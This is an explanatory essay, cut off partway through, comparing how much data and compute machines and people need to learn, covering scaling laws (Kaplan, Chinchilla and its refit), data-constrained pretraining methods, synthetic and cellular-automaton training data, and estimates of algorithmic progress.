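# Data, engineering effort and learning from experience in machines and people

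## What counts as learning from experience, and how is it measured?

A teenager can learn to drive in a few dozen hours of practice, while self-driving car companies train their systems for years on billions of miles of data.

The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, opens with roughly this contrast, and writers on artificial intelligence often use some version of it to argue that machines learn far less efficiently than people. They may be right, but the contrast compares hours with miles, and it leaves out the sixteen years that a sixteen-year-old has spent watching things move. Some terms need defining before anyone can draw a conclusion from the comparison.

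Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve through experience, rather than programs whose rules are all written by hand. The *Introduction* to the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* describes this experience as either recorded data or interactions with an environment. The usual definition of learning comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell (1997), who describes it in the lecture slides for the textbook *Machine Learning* as improving at a task T, by some performance measure P, from experience E. Students mostly meet the formal version, reproduced in Imperial College London's *Definitions of Machine Learning*, in which a program learns from E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a measure P, if its performance on T, as measured by P, improves with E.

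A claim about learning needs to specify the task (T), the experience (E) and the performance measure (P). For a teenager learning to drive, T is driving in ordinary traffic, E is hours of practice, and P might be how often the instructor has to grab the wheel. Someone who says that a machine "needed billions of miles to learn to drive" specifies E but not P. An examiner who passes a seventeen-year-old applies a different P from a company that must run thousands of driverless cars.

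### How a neural network learns

Most current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model's basic task is to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Before training, the developers set the parameters at random. This step is called initialisation, and it is the nearest equivalent to birth for a network. A training program then runs a loop.

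1. The network makes a prediction. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that "Paris" gets 0.2.
2. The program measures the error. The standard measure, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Here it is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero.
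3. The program adjusts the parameters. Calculus gives, for each parameter θ, the slope of the loss L as that parameter changes, and the program moves the parameter a small step downhill: θ becomes θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where η sets the size of the step.
4. The program takes the next stretch of text and starts again.

Very little of this is specific to language. A driving network, for example, can predict how a human driver steered. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes whole attempts at a task and a scoring procedure grades them. Training then adjusts the model to make the high-scoring attempts more likely.

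Training corrects a model directly only where the loss measures its error. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained small models on records of chess games. They left every move in the text but removed the loss wherever a player was replying to check, about 7% of positions. When in check, the resulting model put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal only if the king were not under attack, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. But it had still learned most of what makes one legal reply better than another from the rest of the games. When there were several legal replies, the one it rated most likely was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normal model and 30% by chance.

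### Pretraining, post-training and the current input

A language model can gain from experience by three routes, and they differ in what they leave behind.

For a modern model, pretraining runs the loop over tens of trillions of tokens of text, according to *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026). Pretraining sets all the model's parameters, starting from random values.

Post-training changes the parameters again, through narrower training that uses worked examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning. It builds on the abilities a model gained in pretraining, which may not be enough. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models with 8 billion parameters began to combine two stored facts without writing out the intermediate step only after a trillion tokens of pretraining, even in the simplest cases. If a model lacks such basic operations, a short post-training stage will not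 supply them, and the developers have to go back to something like pretraining.

The third route, in-context learning, changes no parameters. If a user pastes the documentation of an unfamiliar programming library into the model's input, the model will often use the library correctly after that single reading. What it gained is held in a temporary state, which *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes as something the frozen model computes afresh from the context each time. That state is lost when the session ends, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists as a disadvantage of the method. Software around the model can save notes to a file and add them to the input of a later session, but the model has to read them again, with the same parameters as before.

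Changes to a model's parameters outlast the session, though later training can damage them. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured the effects of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. Scores on a test of instruction-following, a typical post-training skill, fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while skills from pretraining hardly changed.

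Mitchell's definition covers all three routes because it doesn't require the learner to retain what it learned. By this definition, a model that masters a company's house style during one session has learned during that session, even if it starts the next one from nothing.

### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Compute efficiency is how little calculation it needs to get there, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). People often use "efficient" without distinguishing the two, but one learner can need less data than another and still need more calculation.

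Two hypothetical models are the same size, so they require the same amount of arithmetic per token, and both end up with the same loss.

| | Different tokens in the data | Passes over the data | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |
| Model B | 100 million | 50 | 5 billion |

Model B needed a tenth of the data but five times the compute, so whether it is the better learner depends on which resource is scarce. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) defines the number of tokens processed, D, as the number of unique tokens, U, times the number of passes over them, N<sub>E</sub>. Sample efficiency concerns U, while compute depends on D and the size of the model.

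Real systems behave like Model B when someone builds them to. In a challenge called Slowrun, entrants get a fixed 100 million tokens of web text and, as *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes it, essentially unlimited compute. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained a series of 1.8-billion-parameter models on that sample and combined their predictions. With 256 passes in total, they matched the loss that a reference recipe would need about 12 times as much data to reach. With 960 passes, that multiple rose to about 12.9. They therefore processed 25.6 billion tokens to match the effect of about 1.2 billion fresh ones, and 96 billion to match about 1.3 billion. Nearly four times the processing raised the multiple by 7 or 8%. The combination that scored best at 256 passes also pools 128 saved models, so every prediction requires 128 runs of a network, although smaller pools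 keep most of the gain.

Rereading the same text is also not enough by itself. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on 200 million tokens and found that too many passes or too many parameters made an ordinary model worse on new text, because it fitted the training text too closely. They avoided this by penalising large parameter values up to thirty times more strongly than usual and by averaging independently trained models. They estimate that, with unlimited size, their best version would need about a fifth of the data that the standard recipe does. This is an extrapolation from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the results show clearly enough that more compute can reduce the data a model needs, though it takes a lot of compute, and increasingly more for each further reduction.

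For most of the history of language models, developers had little reason to use extra compute to learn from less data, because text was plentiful and compute was scarce. That is now changing, as Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the compute spent on pretraining grows fourfold a year while web text grows by 3%. The enormous amounts of data used to train existing models therefore partly reflect a choice to save compute rather than data, and they are a poor measure of the least data the same algorithms would need.

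People disagree about whether a learner should get credit for rereading when it is compared with humans. One reply in the discussion under *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that it should not, because a person replaying a memory takes in nothing new and uses waking time that could have gone to fresh experience. That seems right if experience is measured in time. If it is measured in new information from the world, replay adds none, and a machine that rereads can reasonably be called sample-efficient. Either measure is defensible, as long as the same one applies to both learners.

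### Total and marginal experience

Total experience is everything a learner has taken in since birth or initialisation. Marginal experience is the additional experience a learner who is already competent at other things needs to acquire one more skill.

Comparing the teenager with the self-driving car counts only the teenager's additional experience but nearly all of the machine's. The teenager's few dozen hours of driving leave out a childhood of seeing, moving, judging distances and sitting in the back seat. This is the main objection in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which describes learning to drive as a short fine-tuning after about two decades of pretraining. A child also meets the first words with a prior, meaning whatever a learner already knows or assumes before it meets a task. *Learning to Learn a Language* stresses that a language model starts without such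 a prior and must extract from trillions of tokens what people inherit or pick up elsewhere.

The podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that the gap is not an artefact of bad accounting, because it remains when we compare only the further experience needed for each new skill. Even if trillions of tokens merely bring a model up to where evolution and childhood leave a person, he says, AI developers still pay hundreds of experts for examples of each new skill, whereas an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The LessWrong essay answers that a pretrained model often picks up a new notation from a single example. Both claims could be true of the same model, because they concern different kinds of learning. Patel is discussing post-training, which produces dependable, lasting skill,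 while the essay is discussing in-context learning, which is quick but lost when the session ends.

Another objection compares machines and people given the same total experience. In a separate comment under *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Steven Byrnes, one of the writers the essay disputes, agrees that the driving comparison is unfair as it stands. But he points out that nobody can give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years of varied experience, then thirty hours at the wheel, and get a competent driver. The essay's author gives a scaled-up version of an existing algorithm about a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving, but neither side has a finished experiment to support its view.

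In smaller cases, however, researchers can measure how much additional data a trained model needs to learn something new. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text filtered to contain only 3% of the usual share of documents about Rust, a programming language. The model predicted Rust's distinctive terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model at the same stage. When the researchers restored the documents, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed, from initialisation, to reach the same accuracy. In chess, models that had never been corrected on their replies to check needed under 1% of the from-scratch amount, or 3 to 7.5% counting a short warm-up before the corrections were restored.

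Much of the saving came from chess knowledge relevant to the missing skill, not just from a general ability of trained networks to learn faster. To test this, the researchers made up a false rule by scrambling the labels of the correct replies in a fixed way. A newly initialised network needed almost exactly the same number of tokens to learn either rule. A trained chess model needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one.

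This is good evidence that an ordinary network, trained in the ordinary way, can learn something new from far less additional data than it would need from scratch. It does not fully answer Patel's complaint, because two per cent of what a machine needs from scratch may still be far more than a person needs, and being able to predict Rust terms falls well short of being able to program in Rust. On a set of small coding tasks, the share of the model's attempts that compiled rose from 18% to 37%, but only after it had gone through a further 13% of its training tokens.

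The same experiments show that learners with similarly low starting scores can need very different amounts of data. Among 207 runs in which the model began near the bottom of the scale, its starting score correctly predicted which of two runs would need more data in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A measure based on how far the model's general training had progressed was correct for 85% of pairs.

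### Measuring skill or measuring its price

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that a high score on a task shows little by itself, since a developer with unlimited data, or unlimited freedom to build in the answers, can "buy" any level of skill. The proposal is to treat a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system started with, what it has been through and how far the test departs from the training. In outline, each task contributes

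skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the overall figure is an average across tasks, weighted by how much the assessor values each one.

Chollet defines the quantities exactly, in terms of the length of computer programs. The learner's priors are the fraction of the shortest program solving the task that its initial state already supplies. Its experience is the sum, over every step of training, of how much the new data could reduce the part of that program still missing. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that remains unexplained even given the initial system and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training. Information counts as experience only if it is relevant and new to that learner. If a fast learner absorbs everything in ten steps of a lesson and a slow one takes a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps of experience for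 the fast learner and all hundred for the slow one.

Suppose a language model passes a law exam. To show that it has learned by Mitchell's definition, an assessor only has to show that its marks rise with more training data. To apply Chollet's definition, the assessor would find out how much law and how many practice papers the model had seen, judge how far the exam differed from them, and divide that difference by the amount seen. A top mark after thousands of near-identical questions would then count for very little.

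The formula also makes the dispute over total and marginal experience less important, because priors and experience are both in the denominator. A developer therefore can't exclude pretraining by calling it the starting point. But the starting point still matters for information that a slow learner saw and failed to absorb, which counts as experience if measurement starts at initialisation but isn't counted if it starts after the learner saw it. The formula leaves out compute, so a learner that stores a small data set and trains on it a thousand times isn't penalised for the repetition. Chollet mentions computation, time, energy and risk as other kinds of efficiency that one might add.

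The larger practical problem is that nobody can compute the length of the shortest program for any interesting task, so the formula can only guide the design of tests. It may also fail to capture intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, though it accepts such efficiency as one manifestation. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful.

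A usable test needs something to count. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) counts the actions a player takes to finish each level of an unfamiliar video game on the first run, and compares that with the number of actions people take. This measures marginal experience but leaves out the knowledge and skill the player brings to the game. The designers try to control for these by choosing games that require no language, trivia or large stock of training data.

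## How do more data and compute turn into better performance?

For pretraining, researchers can express the relation between experience and performance as a formula, called a scaling law. In Mitchell's terms, the task is predicting the next token, the experience is the text the model has processed, and the performance measure is the model's loss on text it has not seen. Developers use scaling laws to plan large training runs, which usually cost too much to repeat.

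### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed power laws, so multiplying a resource by a given factor always multiplied the loss by the same fraction. With plenty of data, the loss was proportional to N<sup>−0.076</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size of the model cut the loss by about 5%. Doubling the data cut it by about 6%, and doubling optimally allocated compute cut it by about 3%. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold affected the loss only slightly.

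Larger models also reached a given loss after fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following this advice would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. The largest models of the next two years fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

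In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that, as compute increases, model size and the amount of training data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 3.2 times larger and train on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traces its disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning-rate schedule, which developers set in advance to shrink the training steps over the course of a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, while the steps were still large. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss, so their readings understated what a model could get from a shorter run. Many of their models also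 had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's number, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. It also needed much less compute to run. Chinchilla used a better version of the training algorithm too, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of model size and data, but the two other large models with published scores in the same comparison also did worse than Chinchilla on most of the tests.

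### The formula and its constants

The Chinchilla scaling law gives the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be certain which word follows "She opened the". A/N<sup>α</sup> is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D<sup>β</sup> is the loss added by training it on a limited amount of text. Researchers estimate the five constants by fitting the formula to the final losses of many training runs.

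The first published fit wrongly implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself had used 20, and the paper's two other methods supported a figure near 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 245 runs from the coloured dots in one of the paper's charts, set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this, explaining that they had averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. Rounding β to 0.28 in the printed paper had made the formula fit even worse.

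| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The corrected constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, so the main finding holds, but the original paper overstated the precision of its estimates. It put the exponent for how model size should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would have required some 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) describes a more precise reading of the same chart, which gave a central estimate of 0.50 and a range more than forty times wider than the published one.

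### A worked example

A model of Chinchilla's size has 70 billion parameters and is trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the size penalty is 482.01 ÷ (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>)<sup>0.3478</sup>, or about 0.081. The data penalty is 2085.43 ÷ (1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>)<sup>0.3658</sup>, or about 0.075. Adding both penalties to E gives a loss of 1.974. The table shows what happens when the same model gets more data.

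| Training tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 | |
| 14 trillion | 0.081 | 0.032 | 1.931 | 0.043 |
| 140 trillion | 0.081 | 0.014 | 1.913 | 0.018 |
| 1,400 trillion | 0.081 | 0.006 | 1.905 | 0.008 |

Each tenfold increase in data removes 57% of the remaining loss due to limited data, so each step requires ten times as much data as the one before and reduces the loss by less than half as much. Because the loss is a logarithm, it can be converted back into a probability. At a loss of 1.974, the model gives the right token a geometric average probability of 13.9%. Ten times the data raises this to 14.5%, and a perfect predictor would reach 16.2%.

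These figures are extrapolations, since the runs recovered from the chart go no higher than 16 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens, according to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026). They also depend on the fit. With Hoffmann's constants, the first tenfold increase in data would lower the loss by 0.068 instead of 0.043. The constants were fitted to one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, so a developer with better-curated data would have to fit them again.

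The example also shows why developers split compute between size and data. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, because for each token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more operations to work out the corrections. With ten times Chinchilla's compute, a developer could reach a loss of 1.931 by using ten times the data, 1.929 by making the model ten times larger, or 1.921 by making both about 3.2 times larger. If only one is increased, the penalty from the other soon dominates, so the best split is where the same small percentage increase in either N or D would lower the loss equally. That happens when α·A/N<sup>α</sup> equals β·B/D<sup>β</sup>. For Chinchilla the two sides are 0.0283 and 0.0275, which are nearly equal.

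Even with the best split, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the loss above E. Halving that part of the loss takes about 49 times the compute.

### Why laboratories train past the best split

The Chinchilla split gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which grows with the model's size because producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. A company with millions of users may therefore prefer to train a small model on far more tokens than the split prescribes. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists the ratio of training tokens to parameters for Meta's Llama models. It rose from about 143 for the smallest version of Llama 1 to about 1,875 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

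The formula gives a loss of 2.022 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. A developer using the best split between model size and data could reach the same loss with about 5.5 times less training compute, but the model would have 34 billion parameters and need over four times as much compute to run. On these numbers, the smaller model uses less compute overall once it has processed about 11 trillion tokens for its users. Only the direction of this trade-off is reliable, because the calculation applies the formula well beyond the training runs it was fitted to, and Llama 3 used different data.

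This is another reason not to treat the amount of data behind a model as the least it could have learned from.

### From lower loss to success on tasks

People usually want a lower loss so that the model gets better at tasks such as answering questions or writing working programs. The improvements in the worked example look too small to matter for those tasks.

Small reductions in loss can matter a great deal. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Gopher had a perplexity of 7.75 and Chinchilla 7.16. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so Chinchilla's loss was lower by about 0.08, or 4%. Even that may overstate the improvement, because Chinchilla was more likely to have seen the test articles during training. Yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

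A small drop in loss can bring a large gain in performance, partly because the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy or unimportant. A model can improve a lot at the few tokens that determine whether an answer is right while the average barely changes. Small errors also compound over long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole task about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds just over 60% of the time.

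Average loss is only loosely linked to performance on particular tasks, because a fall in the average does not show which tokens a model predicts better. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared two 3-billion-parameter models that had each processed a trillion tokens, one with nearly ten times as much distinct text as the other. The model with more distinct text had a perplexity less than 3% lower on web text, and its advantage across six sets of questions ranged from 0.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

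Averages over several tests follow the loss more closely than individual test scores do. Kim and colleagues chose their training methods by loss alone and ran the question-answering tests only at the end. Models with a lower loss generally made fewer errors on average. The loss is therefore a good guide to which pretrained model is better overall, but it is poor at predicting whether a model can do a particular job.

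### How far can the same text go?

Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that, under the Chinchilla split, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. The supply of human-written text is limited, so developers need to know how much a model gains from training on the same text more than once.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out. In one comparison, an 8.7-billion-parameter model made four passes over 44 billion tokens, while another made a single pass over 178 billion. The first finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. To describe the general pattern, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

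D′ = U + U·R\*·(1 − e<sup>−R/R\*</sup>)

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth about 3.7 times as much as one pass, and sixteen passes about 10.5 times as much. The total never exceeds 16 times the value of one pass, however many passes the model makes.

Mixing in computer code also helped, even on tests of ordinary language, where adding code could substitute for doubling the amount of text.

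The formula for D′ allows repetition to become useless but not harmful, so it misses the damage that too many passes can do, as Muennighoff and colleagues note. Kim and colleagues saw this damage in their experiments with 200 million tokens. The standard method could not get below a loss of 3.75, no matter how they tuned the number of passes and the size of the model.

With much stronger penalties on large parameter values (a form of regularisation), loss kept falling as models grew, and the trend pointed to 3.43 at unlimited size.

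Ensembling, which means averaging the outputs of independently trained models, lowered the loss further. The models differed only in their starting values and the order of their training text. Three 300-million-parameter models together reached a lower loss than the 3.43 predicted for a single model of any size. Ensembling may help because text contains several clues to the next token, and each independently trained model tends to learn a different subset of them.

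Both together, extrapolated to unlimited model size and an unlimited number of models, give a loss of 3.17. The estimate of a fifth of the data comes from this extrapolation, which gives a 5.17-fold saving. The ensemble actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave a 3.75-fold saving, which is the safer number to quote.

Running many models for every prediction takes a lot of compute, but training a single model on text they generate can avoid most of it. In one experiment, an ensemble of eight models generated text, and a single 300-million-parameter model trained on a mixture of this and the real text kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

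Researchers continued pretraining a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web pages. The combined predictions of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, the largest they report.

That figure probably overstates the benefit. The model trained on 73 billion tokens used settings from an earlier project, while the others used improved ones. Updating the parameters after smaller batches of text alone raised the score of the model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, before any repetition or ensembling. A fair comparison would use the improved settings for the larger run too, and it might then have stayed ahead.

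### What the 2026 work added

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, from June 2026, tests a further kind of regularisation. The model trains on each passage twice, once as written and once with a random share of the tokens hidden, and predicts the next token in both versions. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to memorise a passage by its accidental details. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million different tokens, adding this method to the strong penalties that Kim's team had recommended lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million tokens, the researchers estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times the data.

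Its effect on task performance is harder to interpret. The model improved on six of eight measures. The largest gain was on a set of yes-or-no questions, where its score rose from 45% to 55%, but guessing would score 50%.

The same work shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate a method's advantage. Earlier studies had found that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens, coped much better with repeated text than ordinary models did. In a repeat of the comparison with 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. After both received stronger penalties on large parameters, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from training the ordinary model badly.

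The researchers also found that the Chinchilla formula itself fails when data is scarce. Because it adds the two penalties separately, it implies that extra data lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. In their experiments, the benefit grew with the size of the model, as one would expect if a small model cannot absorb everything in the text it already has. They propose a formula called SoftQ, in which U is again the number of different tokens:

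L(N, U) = E + (A/N<sup>ρ</sup> + B/U<sup>ρ/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α/ρ</sup>

SoftQ puts model size and data inside the same bracket, so a severe shortage of one reduces the value of the other, and ρ controls how sharply. The researchers fitted SoftQ and the older Chinchilla formula to runs with up to 300 million tokens, then used each to predict the results at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for Chinchilla. This is a reason to be cautious about using the Chinchilla formula to estimate what an enormous model could learn from very little text.

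### Making training text from existing text

Synthetic data is another way to get more from a fixed amount of data. If a stronger model writes the new text, the knowledge in it comes from that model's training data, so we can't tell how much a learner can get from its own data. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by training the model that writes the new text on the same text as the final model.

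1. A search program finds pairs of documents on related subjects, such as a research paper and a program that implements it.
2. A model already pretrained on the collection trains further on these pairs, learning to write the second document when given the first.
3. This model receives documents from the whole collection and writes a new, related document for each.
4. A new model trains from the beginning on the real and synthetic documents together.

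Given a forum post reviewing coffee houses in San Diego, for example, the model generating the synthetic text produced an essay on espresso machines and beans. Such text contains no new observations of the world, and the model adds mistakes. But ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, and the synthetic text highlights what related documents have in common. The researchers suggest that the method helps because current networks are poor at making these connections unaided. A network that has read "A is B", for instance, often fails to infer that B is A.

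In the smaller of two experiments, each 3-billion-parameter model processed 200 billion tokens, including repeats. A model trained 20 times on the same 10 billion real tokens answered 47.7% of test questions correctly. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised that score by 2.3 percentage points, while using 200 billion different real tokens raised it by 5.5. The synthetic text gave 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In the larger experiment, with 50 billion real tokens and a trillion processed, it gave 48%. However, the comparison model in that experiment had only 482 billion different tokens, about ten times as much text rather than 20.

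The synthetic text improved with scale. An automated check found factual errors in 15.1% of synthetic documents in the smaller experiment and 8.7% in the larger one, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

### Training first on patterns with no language

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic data that contains no words. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the state of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, a small neural network determines how each cell changes.

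1. A program fills a 12-by-12 grid with random states, ten of which are possible, and creates a small network with random parameters to serve as the rule.
2. It applies the rule repeatedly and records each grid. It keeps only sequences that a standard compression program cannot shrink below half their size, which removes the most repetitive ones.
3. It turns each two-by-two block of cells into a token, so that a sequence of grids becomes a kind of text.
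4. A language model trains on 164 million of these tokens, predicting the next one as usual.
5. The researchers reset the parts of the model that handle particular tokens, keep everything else, and begin ordinary pretraining on language.

Each sequence follows a new rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids and apply it to the next, rather than rely on memorisation. This resembles the in-context learning that people value in language models.

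The head start from training on automata lasted through 98 billion tokens of educational web text. A 3-billion-parameter model given this head start finished with about 6% lower perplexity than one trained without it, and reached the other model's final level 1.6 times faster. In a separate comparison, 164 million automaton tokens gave a better start than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Resetting the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier parts of its input, removed much of the benefit. This supports the idea that the model had learned a general way of using context.

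The effect on tasks was uneven again. Given 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem, a 1.6-billion-parameter model solved 37.9% of them with the automaton data and 36.6% without it. On a set of varied reasoning tasks, with four attempts each, the data raised its score from 25.9% to 36.5%. With ten or more possible states per cell, the benefit peaked at a moderate amount of automaton data.

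### What the savings cost

Most of these methods reduce the data needed by using much more compute. For 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues' rule of thumb for ensembles implies training five 1.4-billion-parameter models for 16 passes each, which takes about 1.3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. By Hoffmann's estimates, that is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion fresh tokens, or 100 times as much text, so no developer with access to those tokens would choose the ensemble.

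| Method | Benefit | Cost in compute | Scale of the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes over the text | Nearly as good as 4 times the data | Same as for fresh text | 8.7 billion parameters, 44 billion different tokens |
| Strong regularisation and ensembling | 3.75 times less data | Many passes, several models | 1.4 billion parameters per model, 200 million different tokens |
| Hiding tokens | About 1.3 times less data | Roughly double per step | 1.4 billion parameters, up to 400 million different tokens |
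| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | 42–48% of the gain from 10 to 20 times the data | An earlier model, its further training, and the writing of the text | 3 billion parameters, up to 50 billion different tokens |
| Neural cellular automata | Up to 1.6 times less language data | Under 0.2% more tokens | 3 billion parameters, 98 billion tokens |

Yang's team describe their comparisons as matched for compute, but they count only the tokens that the final model processes and leave out the compute used to produce the synthetic text. In the table, only the automata reduce both the language data and the total compute.

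These tests used far fewer tokens than the tens of trillions used to train the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth as many, and the fitted trends suggest that the saving would persist with more data. Lee and colleagues leave training on trillions of tokens to future work. The savings from different methods may also overlap, since a model that already learns more from each passage has less to gain from another method that does the same.

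## Has progress come from better data or better algorithms?

Scaling laws assume a fixed training method and source of text, but both change from one generation of models to the next. Since 2019, developers have replaced most parts of the standard training method and have begun selecting training text much more carefully. In small experiments covering those years, better text reduced the compute needed by more than better methods did. The relative contributions are far less certain for the largest models, partly because some methods help more as compute increases.

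### Reading a gain off two curves

Suppose a developer trains a series of models with an old method, each with more compute than the last, and plots their loss against compute, then does the same with a new method. If the old method needs 10<sup>20</sup> operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup>, the new method has a compute efficiency gain of 5 at that loss. The same calculation works with test scores instead of loss.

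Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. With a gain of 5, a model trained with the new method using 10<sup>20</sup> operations has an effective compute of 5 × 10<sup>20</sup>, because the old method would need that many operations to match it.

A single number is enough only if the gain is the same at every scale. Suppose that the part of the loss above its minimum is a<sub>1</sub>/C<sup>b<sub>1</sub></sup> for the old method and a<sub>2</sub>/C<sup>b<sub>2</sub></sup> for the new one. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain of

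(a<sub>1</sub>/a<sub>2</sub>)<sup>1/b<sub>2</sub></sup> × C<sup>1 − b<sub>1</sub>/b<sub>2</sub></sup>,

where C is the compute that the old method uses. If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is constant. If the new method has the larger exponent, its advantage keeps growing. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, for example, every thousandfold increase in compute would roughly triple the gain. Researchers call an improvement of this sort scale-dependent.

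### Halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of past gains. The researchers collected results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection of text called the Penn Treebank. They fitted these results to a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year.

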